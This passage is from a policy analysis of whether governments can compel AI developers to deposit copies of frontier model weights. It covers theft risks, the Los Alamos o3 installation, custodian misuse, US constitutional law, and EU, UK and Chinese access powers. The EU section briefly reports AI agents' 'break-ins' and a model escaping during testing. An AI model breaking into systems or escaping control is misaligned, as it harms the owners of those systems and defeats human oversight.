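The LLaMA and Mistral leaks also support the case against escrow, because both came from copies that the developers had given to others. Meta had sent LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

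Developers have had security failures too. In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum, though reportedly not the systems where the company builds its models. In 2024, prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account.

Instead of stealing weights, a rival may use distillation, in which it sends a model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Kelley (2026), in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, reports that the NSA, the FBI and CISA have warned about "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" Chinese efforts of this kind. Distillation makes theft less necessary for a company that wants to catch up commercially, but the weights still have value to a thief because the imitation may be weaker than the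 original.

Governments also have forms of protection that companies can't easily buy. Nuclear laboratories have armed guards, staff with security clearances and networks with no connection to the internet. Intelligence agencies can learn that a foreign service is planning an attack. RAND's requirements for SL5 include protection equivalent to what the United States gives some of its most highly classified intelligence.

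The nuclear laboratories have had lapses too. In 2000, two hard drives with nuclear weapons data disappeared from a vault at Los Alamos National Laboratory and later turned up behind a photocopier. In 2006, police found classified documents from the laboratory in a contractor employee's trailer. In July 2025, hackers used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to enter systems at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that oversees Los Alamos. The department said the attack had affected very few systems, and there was no known loss of classified information.

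### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

A government site has already received a frontier developer's weights. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*, the company would work with Microsoft on the installation, and scientists from the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share the model.

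According to *The classified frontier* (2026), a repost of a newsletter article, an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security officers and locked metal briefcases that contained the weights of o3, then the company's leading reasoning model. They had to carry the weights in by hand because Venado was on a classified network with no outside connection.

The official announcements support the main points but don't mention the briefcases. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed in August that o3 was running on Venado, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year. NNSA (2025) referred more generally to OpenAI's latest "o-series" models. Together, these are good evidence that the laboratory received a working copy, but the details of the journey come from the newsletter.

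Who controls the copy is less clear. A private contractor, Triad National Security, manages Los Alamos for NNSA. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would review some uses and advise on safety. But the laboratory's announcement doesn't specify who holds the encryption keys, whether OpenAI can withdraw the model, or what must happen to the weights when the partnership ends. An escrow agreement would have to settle these points.

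The installation also served a different purpose from a reference copy. Los Alamos uses the model for national security research, including studies of how plutonium ages. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) reports that the model has access to some of the country's most sensitive data on nuclear weapons. Scientists from three laboratories can use it, whereas some of RAND's specialists wanted the number of people with access to weights kept in the low tens. Every additional user makes the system harder to protect, even though using a model isn't the same as having access to its files.

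The Los Alamos case shows that a leading developer will let its weights leave the company if it accepts the customer and the security arrangements. A vault for approved models could use the same guards and kind of delivery. It wouldn't need a supercomputer with 2,560 main processors, and it should have far fewer users.

### The size of the safety institutes

CAISI's annual budget of $15 million would pay for about one day of operations at Los Alamos, a nuclear laboratory that spends roughly $5 billion a year. The attacker described in the SL5 threat model could spend more on one operation than CAISI would receive in 66 years.

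Britain's AI Security Institute is well funded for testing models. The government launched its predecessor in 2023 with £100 million, and by 2025 the institute said it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. But its specialists are mainly AI researchers, and running a secure vault takes different skills.

Guards alone would take up about a tenth of CAISI's budget. Keeping two guards on duty at all times requires about ten employees, since a year has 8,760 hours and one employee works about 1,800 of them. At an assumed $150,000 each, they would cost $1.5 million a year. With the estimated $9.6 million for staff and chips to run five developers' models, the total is $11.1 million, or about three quarters of CAISI's budget, before the cost of a secure building.

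CAISI could instead keep the weights in another agency's facilities. The Decoder reported that CAISI's newer agreements with developers already allow testing in classified environments. This would be cheaper and probably safer than building its own facility, but a defence, energy or intelligence agency would then physically hold the weights and might have its own uses for them.

### If the government uses the copy itself

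A custodian can misuse a model even if no one steals it. An employee might abuse their access, as Ron Harris did in Nevada. In 2013, the NSA's inspector general listed 12 cases from the previous decade in which people deliberately misused the NSA's surveillance systems, some to spy on their partners. Logs and a rule that two people must be present should deter this kind of abuse, which is usually against the custodian's own interests.

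They would do less to stop a government that wanted to use the copy for military or intelligence work. A model that can find unknown software flaws would be valuable to an agency that breaks into foreign networks. The versions with reduced safeguards that CAISI often receives would be especially useful. The developer might prohibit such work in its contracts but could no longer enforce the prohibition by cutting off access.

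Governments have sometimes put intelligence gathering ahead of security. RAND notes that the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a company that sold encryption equipment, and weakened its devices to read customers' messages. The NSA reportedly knew about the flaw that EternalBlue exploited for more than five years before warning Microsoft. An agency that finds a dangerous ability in a stored model would face a similar choice between reporting it and using it.

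CAISI might not be able to refuse a request from security officials. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which relies largely on unnamed sources, reports that administration officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order. Two months earlier, the White House had asked CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started the job. Some officials linked the request to the administration's dispute with Anthropic. The episode shows how quickly control over a testing agency can change after developers have agreed to work with it, though it didn't involve stored weights.

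A law could limit use of the copy to safety tests and investigations, forbid transfers to other agencies and set a date for deletion. It could also make misuse a crime and let the developer inspect the access log. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends stronger internal checks for a different case, a hypothetical US government project to develop advanced AI: a technically qualified board with legal power to block important decisions, a separate internal audit team and protection for whistleblowers. A custodian could adopt all three, but a board that the president can dismiss would offer limited protection.

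Secrecy would make any such rules harder to enforce. If an intelligence agency copied the weights to a classified network, the developer might never find out, and a court could not rule unless someone brought a case. Splitting the decryption key among outside holders would restrain the agency only until it first decrypted the copy, so the holders would also need to supervise the tests and confirm that the agency wiped the machines afterwards.

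## Can United States law compel a deposit?

As of the end of November 2026, no federal statute expressly required developers to deposit a frontier model's weights with anyone. The government tested models with developers' permission. Congress could require deposits, but the law would have to survive constitutional challenges over property, searches and speech.

### What the government receives now

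CAISI's testing agreements go back to August 2024, when its predecessor, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* states that the institute would receive "access" to the companies' major new models. Both companies had renegotiated their terms by May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed up. Tom's Hardware points out that CAISI still had no permanent legal standing then, because Congress had not passed any of the draft bills that would provide it.

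NIST says the agreements cover tests before and after release, and that evaluators from other parts of the government may take part. A developer that did hand over files might therefore be giving them to more than one agency. A handover is most likely in classified testing, where somebody may have to carry the weights in, as OpenAI reportedly did at Los Alamos. Even then, the developer could bring them on its own locked machine and take it back after the tests.

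President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It goes beyond CAISI by directing officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, based on their cyber capabilities. An earlier plan had a 90-day window, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*.

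The order calls for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual-property protections, but it doesn't mention weights, copies or what happens to a model after the 30 days. Mondaq notes that officials still had to work out the safeguards for weights and trade secrets. The unpublished August framework may address these points. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the framework exempts American open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or disclose who took part, according to CBS News, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that his company had submitted its Astra model.

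The public record shows that the government tests frontier models, but not whether any developer has handed over weights under CAISI's agreements, the order or the framework, or whether any agency has kept a copy.

Developers may also have less choice than the word "voluntary" implies. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, reports in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that ten days after the order, the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then waited until July for permission to launch more widely. These events show that the government has ways to keep a model off the market, though they don't prove that officials would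 punish a developer for refusing a test. An official who wanted a copy of the weights could ask for one during such a standoff, and the developer might agree without any law requiring it.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026 to make the tests compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before their first release and again after any substantial modification. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could extend this by another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The reported terms don't require a deposit, whereas S. 2938 would make developers provide the weights on request.

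### The Defense Production Act

The existing law that comes closest to reaching weights is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. President Biden relied on it in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains that the order made companies report who owned and possessed the weights of certain powerful models and how they protected them. Companies also had to report on training and on tests in which people tried to make the models misbehave. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* reports that a White House spokesperson had told *MIT Technology Review* the mandate would be enforceable. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

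A company could have met the duty to report on its weights with a short letter stating where it stored them, how many employees had access and what type of encryption it used. It would still have been the only one with the weights. A duty to surrender a copy would end that exclusive possession, which gives a secret most of its value.

LawAI identified section 705 of the act as the order's likely legal basis. The section lets the president obtain information, require reports, and inspect a company's records, premises or property where this is necessary or appropriate to administer the act. A government lawyer could argue that weights are information and that inspecting a file often means copying it. But the government usually uses section 705 to find weaknesses in the supply chains that national defence depends on. An analysis in Lawfare calls this part of the act a "potpourri" of administrative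 provisions and concludes that compelled disclosure of a model doesn't fit neatly into any of the act's powers.

The act's history supports that conclusion. It originally had a separate title for requisitioning private property with compensation for the owner, which Congress let lapse in 1953. It would be odd if the power to gather information had always allowed the government to take the same property without payment. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court has also expected clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a new power of great economic importance. The power to keep a permanent government store of every leading AI model might well qualify.

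Title I of the act is more forceful, letting the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and make companies accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic give up its limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026). LawAI thought he probably meant Title I and called this "an enormous escalation" from Biden's reporting rules. It added that the 2023 precedent makes it harder for a company to argue that the act doesn't cover AI at all, but doesn't make every demand lawful.

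Title I might support an order for a model that the military wants to buy and use, but it would be a stretch to describe evidence for a possible safety investigation as a defence contract. The act is also temporary. According to Lawfare, the most recent extension ends in September 2026. Section 705 is among the parts that expire, so any later demand would need a renewal. Like S. 2938, the act does not provide for a custodian or release conditions.

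### What Monsanto gave the EPA

Congress could settle the question of authority by passing a law that plainly required a deposit. That law would still be subject to the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The leading case on secrets given to a regulator is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984).

Monsanto had to submit health, safety and environmental data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides for sale. It had spent more than $23 million on such data. Monsanto sued over the EPA's power to use the data when considering competitors' applications and, under a 1978 law, to publish much of it.

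The Supreme Court first held that a trade secret is property, because state law treats it that way, and its value lies in the owner's power to keep others out. The Court then considered several factors to decide whether the EPA had taken that property. The deciding factor was whether Monsanto could reasonably have expected the EPA to keep the data confidential and not use it for others.

The answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data. Before October 1972, the law did not guarantee confidentiality, so Monsanto had no claim for data submitted then. From then until September 1978, companies could mark trade secrets, and the law required the EPA to protect them. If the EPA disclosed or used those secrets in breach of that guarantee, it would be taking Monsanto's property. The Court found no taking for data submitted after September 1978, because the law by then set out what the EPA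 could do with the data, and a company that submitted it anyway was accepting a known condition in return for permission to sell a pesticide.

Closed weights, unlike open ones, are almost certainly trade secrets, since developers guard them and their value depends on secrecy. A developer that gave CAISI a copy under a firm promise to delete it after 30 days would be in the position Monsanto was in between 1972 and 1978, and would have a good claim if the government kept the copy or used it for something else. The promise should be in a signed agreement, though. Monsanto's guarantee came from a statute, whereas Executive Order 14409 calls for confidentiality but disclaims, in its final section, any right enforceable against the government.

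For a future deposit law, the precedent favours the government. If Congress announced the conditions in advance, connected them to public safety and let developers deploy in return, a court could treat the deposit as given in exchange for approval. However, the Court noted that Monsanto could forgo registration and sell its products abroad. S. 2938 would leave developers no such alternative, because its deployment ban also covers foreign commerce.

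### Raisins, cigarettes and library books

Later cases make it harder to call a demand voluntary. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a programme meant to stabilise raisin prices required growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47% in one year and 30% in the next. Marvin and Laura Horne refused, and the department fined them about $480,000 for the value of the raisins and more than $200,000 as a penalty.

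The Supreme Court held that the government has to pay when it physically takes personal property, just as it does when it takes land. Courts don't weigh the owner's expectations in such cases, although the Court did so in Monsanto's. The government argued that the Hornes had chosen to sell raisins and could have grown something else. The Court replied that selling produce is not a special benefit that the government can make conditional on giving up constitutional rights. It distinguished Monsanto's case on the ground that raisins are a healthy food, not dangerous pesticides.

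In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law requiring tobacco companies to list the additives in each brand in order of quantity. The state could publish the lists if that might benefit public health. The majority considered the requirement a taking of trade secrets, though its judges disagreed on the reasons. The lead opinion found that publication would destroy the value of the recipes. It also rejected the argument that the companies had accepted the rule by selling cigarettes in Massachusetts, because the state offered them nothing comparable to a pesticide registration.

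The decision is weaker evidence against a sealed deposit of weights than it first appears, because the companies stood to lose their secrets when the state could publish them. Weights that a custodian keeps sealed retain most of their commercial value. A statute that let the custodian share the weights with other researchers, or with a competitor hired as an evaluator, would be much closer to the Massachusetts law.

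The closest case on deposits is *Valancourt Books v. Garland* (2023). Under section 407 of the Copyright Act, publishers must give the Library of Congress two copies of each work they publish. Valancourt, a small press that republishes forgotten fiction, prints its books on demand. In 2018 the Copyright Office demanded copies of 341 of them and threatened fines. The press offered to sell the copies at cost. The office later shortened the list to 240 books but still demanded them for free.

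The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that requiring the publisher Valancourt to deposit its books was a taking. American authors once had to deposit copies to secure a copyright, so they got something in return. Today copyright arises automatically once an author writes the work down, and an owner who refuses to deposit copies still keeps the copyright. Valancourt was therefore giving up its books for nothing. The government argued that publishers could avoid the requirement by abandoning their copyrights, but the court saw no simple, free way for them to do so.

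A developer could use this reasoning against any law that demanded weights without offering approval in return. S. 2938 is vulnerable to this argument because the proposed department would not approve models. The bill's supporters could answer that the developer receives the right to deploy. The developer would reply that it already has that right, just as the Hornes could sell raisins before the government demanded a share of them.

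### A pesticide or a raisin?

The outcome could depend on whether judges see a frontier model as a dangerous product that needs a permit or as ordinary software. Evaluations showing that the model could help someone make a pathogen would strengthen the government's case. But the United States has never required licences for software in general, and Executive Order 14409 expressly declines to authorise a licensing requirement for AI models. A deposit rule would be easier to defend as part of an approval system than on its own.

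The Supreme Court has been more permissive towards inspections. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), it found a taking when California let union organisers enter farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. But it wrote that the government may generally make access for ordinary safety inspections a condition of a permit. In land-use cases, such conditions must be connected to the harm the permitted activity might cause and roughly proportional to it. Requiring a developer to let an inspector visit and hash the approved file should pass that test easily. Requiring a permanent copy would burden the developer more, and the developer could argue that a registered hash and a duty to preserve the file would serve nearly the same purpose.

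The physical form of the demand also matters. If a regulator ordered the developer to supply drives, the drives would be personal property, like raisins or books. The regulator could avoid this by copying the file onto its own drives. It would then receive only information, and a court would be more likely to apply the flexible test from Monsanto's case. No court has decided how either test applies to weights.

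Even if the deposit is a taking, the government may not owe much. Compensation depends on the owner's loss, not the government's gain. In *Brown v. Legal Foundation of Washington* (2003), the Supreme Court let a state pay for legal aid with the interest on certain client funds held by lawyers. It reasoned that the clients could not have earned any net interest themselves, so they had lost nothing. A developer that deposits a sealed copy still has its own weights and customers, so its loss may also be small.

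It does bear a risk of theft. Suppose that keeping a model secret is worth $1 billion to its developer, and that a custodian that tests its copy for four weeks a year has the 0.32% yearly risk of theft from the earlier example. The expected loss is

0.0032 × $1 billion = $3.2 million a year.

For a copy that stayed in the vault, with a 0.1% risk of theft, the expected loss would be $1 million. It is uncertain whether a court would compensate a developer for that risk before a theft occurred. If thieves stole the copy, the developer might struggle to recover anything, because the government would argue that the thieves had taken the property. A deposit law could settle this in advance by making the government liable for losses from its copy.

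A successful takings claim would not necessarily stop the deposit. Courts usually award money and are reluctant to block a programme if the owner can sue for compensation afterwards. The Hornes instead refused to comply and challenged the fine. Few developers would want to try that under a law like S. 2938, which would impose fines of at least $1 million a day.

### Inspections, subpoenas and Regulation AT

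The Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, protects business premises as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses entry. Such a warrant is fairly easy to get because, even without suspecting a violation, the inspector can obtain one by showing that the business was chosen under a neutral inspection plan.

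Courts make an exception to the warrant requirement for closely regulated industries. Under *New York v. Burger* (1987), officials may inspect these businesses without a warrant if the government has a substantial interest, surprise visits are necessary, and the law limits when and how inspectors may search. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said it had placed only four industries in this category: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It refused to add hotels, although cities had long regulated them. Frontier AI has a much shorter regulatory history, so a deposit law shouldn't rely on this exception.

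A regulator could instead send the developer a subpoena, a formal demand for documents or other evidence. Courts usually enforce an agency's subpoena if the demand is within its authority, reasonably specific and relevant to its investigation. The recipient must be able to take objections to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty. The hotel owners in *Patel* had no such opportunity, since they could be arrested on the spot for refusing to show police their guest records. For weights, a duty judge could hear the developer's objections while an inspector sealed the original file.

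Companies objected strongly when the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, tried to bypass this process. In November 2015 it proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). Firms that used computers to trade futures would have had to keep their source code in a repository and open it to the CFTC or the Justice Department on request, without a subpoena. The commission wanted to be able to investigate when a faulty algorithm disrupted a market. But the code was among the firms' most valuable secrets, because a competitor could use it to copy or exploit their strategies.

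After many objections, the CFTC revised the proposal in November 2016. Its staff would now need either a subpoena or a "special call" approved by the commissioners. The revision passed two to one. Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo dissented, arguing that the special call would still deprive firms of the legal protection a subpoena gives them before they hand over their property. Critics also doubted that the agency could keep the code safe.

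Giancarlo became the CFTC's head in January 2017, and the proposal went no further. In June 2020, under his successor, Heath Tarbert, the commission formally withdrew it and instead proposed general principles for managing the risks of electronic trading, with the main duties falling on exchanges. No court had ruled on Regulation AT, so its failure is evidence about politics more than about constitutional law.

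Under Regulation AT, firms would have kept their own code. In that respect it was closer to the fingerprint position than to regulator custody, and it still failed. Developers of frontier models would probably fight a compulsory deposit at least as hard. A bill that required a subpoena to open the copy would remove the most damaging objection to the CFTC's proposal. A sealed deposit makes this easier to arrange, because the regulator can receive the evidence immediately without being able to look at it.

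### Are weights speech?

Developers may also rely on the First Amendment. Federal appeals courts have treated source code as a form of speech because programmers use it to communicate ideas. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), one court applied this reasoning to encryption code that a professor wanted to post online. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

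It is harder to say whether weights are speech. People don't read them to learn somebody's ideas, and training sets the numbers without anyone choosing them individually. But developers make many choices about what a model should say, and researchers do study and exchange weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections anyway. The traditional model for such protections is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court allowed film censorship only if the censor decided quickly, went to court promptly and had to prove its case.

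These safeguards would matter most if a regulator could block a model's release. A deposit alone would not stop anyone from publishing or require the developer to express a view it rejected. The more troubling precedent for a deposit is *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), which concerned California's requirement that charities give the state attorney general the names of their major donors. The state was supposed to keep the lists private but had accidentally posted almost 2,000 of them on its website.

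The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it burdened the donors' freedom of association. California had collected donor lists from tens of thousands of charities, almost never used them to start an investigation, and could have asked individual charities for them when it suspected fraud. A developer could make the same complaint about a regulator that stored every frontier model and opened hardly any. The developer would first have to persuade a court that depositing weights burdens speech or association, which is doubtful. The regulator would also have a better reason than California did to collect copies in advance, since a developer could delete a model before a subpoena arrived.

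### Keeping the deposit secret

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, but Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court read this exemption broadly in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), holding that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Closed weights easily meet that standard, so the risk that a journalist could obtain a model through FOIA is very small.

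However, the exemption only permits an agency to withhold records; the obligation to do so comes from the Trade Secrets Act. A federal employee who discloses a trade secret without legal authority must lose their job and can go to prison for up to a year. The company can't sue under that act, but *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) established that it can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its information. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act has its own confidentiality rule for anything the president obtains under that section, though the president may override the rule for national defence.

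These laws restrict disclosure much more than they restrict use. In Monsanto's case, the Supreme Court found that the Trade Secrets Act gave no assurance against the EPA's internal use of the company's data. An agency that ran a deposited model for intelligence work, without showing the weights to outsiders, might break no secrecy law. The deposit statute would therefore need its own limit on use.

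If a private escrow agent held the copy, its staff might face only a civil suit for a leak, because the Trade Secrets Act applies to federal officers and employees, unless the escrow statute extended the Act's criminal penalty to them. FOIA can still cover records that a contractor manages for an agency, and it does not authorise an agency to withhold anything from Congress. A committee investigating an AI accident might ask for the weights, and the statute should provide for supervised tests instead of another copy.

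Federal record-keeping law could also prevent a regulator from deleting a retired model on time. Agencies generally may not destroy official records without authority from the National Archives, and a model that an agency had received and tested might count as a record. A deposit law that set a deletion date would therefore have to override this rule.

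## Legal powers in Europe, Britain and China, and copies held abroad

European Union law, unlike any American statute, explicitly lets a regulator demand access to model weights, and developers that refuse risk large fines. But the EU rules don't create a store of approved models, and it is unclear whether they let officials take a copy away. Britain relies on developers' consent, while China's published rules call for documents and test results. Most leading closed models belong to American companies, which would have to comply with US export controls to give European or British regulators a copy.

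### What the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand

The European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office, and normally begins by requesting documents. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets it request the technical documents that developers must prepare and any other information it needs to assess compliance. A court would probably not let the Commission use Article 91 to obtain weights, even if an official argued that they count as information, because Article 92 deals separately with access to models and sets its own conditions.

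The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to judge compliance when the documents aren't enough, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must give reasons and a deadline, and it may appoint independent experts to do the tests.

Article 101 sets the fines, including for refusing access. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Fines at S. 2938's minimum of $1 million a day would take more than a year and a half to reach a similar total.

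National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 74* lets them see a system's source code only if they need it to assess conformity and have exhausted other tests or found them insufficient. The article doesn't mention weights, but Annex VII gives private certification bodies access to a trained model's parameters when other methods of checking a high-risk system have failed. The EU has postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems.

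Amendments adopted in 2026 gave the AI Office more power over certain AI systems, including chatbots made by the developer of the underlying model. It can now inspect premises, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, published by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. It also has the powers of a product-safety authority, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*. Such authorities can acquire samples of a product, even under a false identity, and take them apart. For a model that runs on the developer's servers, the sample would probably be only a customer account, though that would be useful for testing the service without warning.

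### Whether access includes a copy

The European Commission's detailed rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), are more explicit than the act. Access may include the weights, the source code, the machines that host the model and "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". Access must suit the evaluation's aims, and the developer must not impose constraints that materially impede the work. The Commission may also make the developer switch off logs of what the evaluators do, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation.

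A lawyer for the Commission could argue that these rules cover copying. Some employees can copy the weights, so an official with the same access could too. Evaluators who retrain a model to remove its refusals need a working copy they can change. The Commission also has a reason to keep evidence, because it has five years to impose a fine, and steps in its investigation can extend this to ten.

The arguments against a permanent copy are stronger. Article 78, on confidentiality, lets authorities request only data that is strictly necessary for their work. They must protect the data and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. The implementing regulation applies the same duties to outside experts. An official investigating a particular violation could justify keeping a model's weights until the case ended, but would struggle to justify keeping every model's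 weights in case of a future accident.

Article 78 also distinguishes access from copying. When a police or immigration authority develops its own high-risk system, the act lets supervisors see the documentation or obtain a copy of it. EU competition law likewise gives inspectors an express right to copy business records. In *Nexans v Commission* (2020), the EU's highest court ruled that competition inspectors could copy a cable maker's data and finish examining it in Brussels. The inspectors had taken the copies there in sealed envelopes and opened them in front of the company's lawyers. The Commission could handle weights the same way if it could not finish its tests at the developer's site.

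The most defensible reading is therefore that the Commission may make a temporary copy for a specific evaluation if no lesser measure is enough. No court has ruled on this. The act has no approval stage for general-purpose models, so, as with S. 2938, there are no approved weights to use as a reference.

The Commission might instead order a developer not to delete a model. The implementing regulation allows urgent interim measures where there is a risk of serious damage, which could include such an order. But when the rules were in draft, CCIA Europe (2026), a technology trade association, argued that the act gives the Commission no power to impose interim measures on developers of general-purpose models. A developer could make the same argument in court.

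Industry also tried to keep weights out of the rules, but the final version still refers to them. BSA (2026), a software trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, argued that compulsory access to weights contradicts the strict control over them that regulators otherwise expect of developers. It wanted the Commission to use monitored API access, joint tests or secure hardware that stays in the developer's custody instead. Joint tests at the developer's site could let an inspector hash the weight file, but API access alone would not.

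BSA's objection to switching off logs is more persuasive. Without logs, a developer can't check that officials used the weights only for the evaluation. The rules don't clearly permit or forbid copying, so someone might copy the weights without the developer ever finding out. BSA suggested that both sides agree on a logging system in advance, which would keep the questions secret while still monitoring the weights.

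### The Commission's first months of enforcement

The new powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission could evaluate models before release. But a Commission official later said it wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but would if a model escaped and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

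Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists doubted whether the EU AI Act covered the summer's incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. If they are right, the Commission can't insist on attending a model's pre-release evaluation to record the hash of its weights.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

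On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' break-ins, including how many there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were responsible. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She said the Commission could open investigations.

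These are all requests for information, and the Commission has not announced a demand for any model's weights. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September, three months after the company's selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). This is evidence that an EU body can use the model, but not that it has a copy.

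### Britain's voluntary arrangement

Britain's AI Security Institute is a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It isn't a regulator, and no statute entitles it to see a developer's models. It tests models under voluntary agreements with companies. In late 2024, for example, it and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

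The institute can run such tests without holding the weights. It can download open-weight models, but there is no public confirmation that it has ever held the weights of a closed one.

The institute's lack of legal power may help it get access to models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that laboratories are reluctant to let the EU's AI Office test their models because it is a regulator. If Parliament made the institute a compulsory custodian, developers might stop volunteering the internal information and early versions they now share. A separate custodian would reduce that risk, because the institute could go on testing models without having to enforce the deposit. Currently, however, Britain has no legal remedy if a developer withdraws or deletes a model the institute has tested.

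### What Chinese developers file

China comes closer to approving models before the public uses them. Its 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI cover public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include general chatbots. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

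Under rules from 2022, the algorithm filing contains the provider's name, the type of service, where it will be used, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the information intended for publication. The provider has ten working days to report changes to these details. Large language models go through a further registration, and the application includes the security assessment, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

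A 2024 technical document, which China has since developed into a national standard, details the requirements for the assessment. The provider needs at least 10,000 blocked keywords and 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion to discrimination. Assessors put a random sample of at least 1,000 of these questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer.

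These rules don't require providers to submit weights or a hash. Under the 2024 document, providers are to back up their models to keep the service running, but they hold the backups themselves. After a major update, providers must organise a new security assessment.

The CAC could use the test questions as a crude check for model substitution by asking them again a year later and comparing the results. But the provider supplied the questions and could train a changed model to pass. A high score would show only that the model still met the standard, which many different models could do.

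The CAC may be able to get weights in other ways. Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms during an inspection and to give the necessary technical and data support. Officials could interpret "support" to include the weights, and a Chinese company would find it hard to refuse. It is not publicly known whether officials have used the article this way.

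Many Chinese developers publish their weights anyway. RUSI notes that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face. Any regulator in the world can save a copy of published weights and compute its hash without the developer's help.

### When sending weights becomes an export

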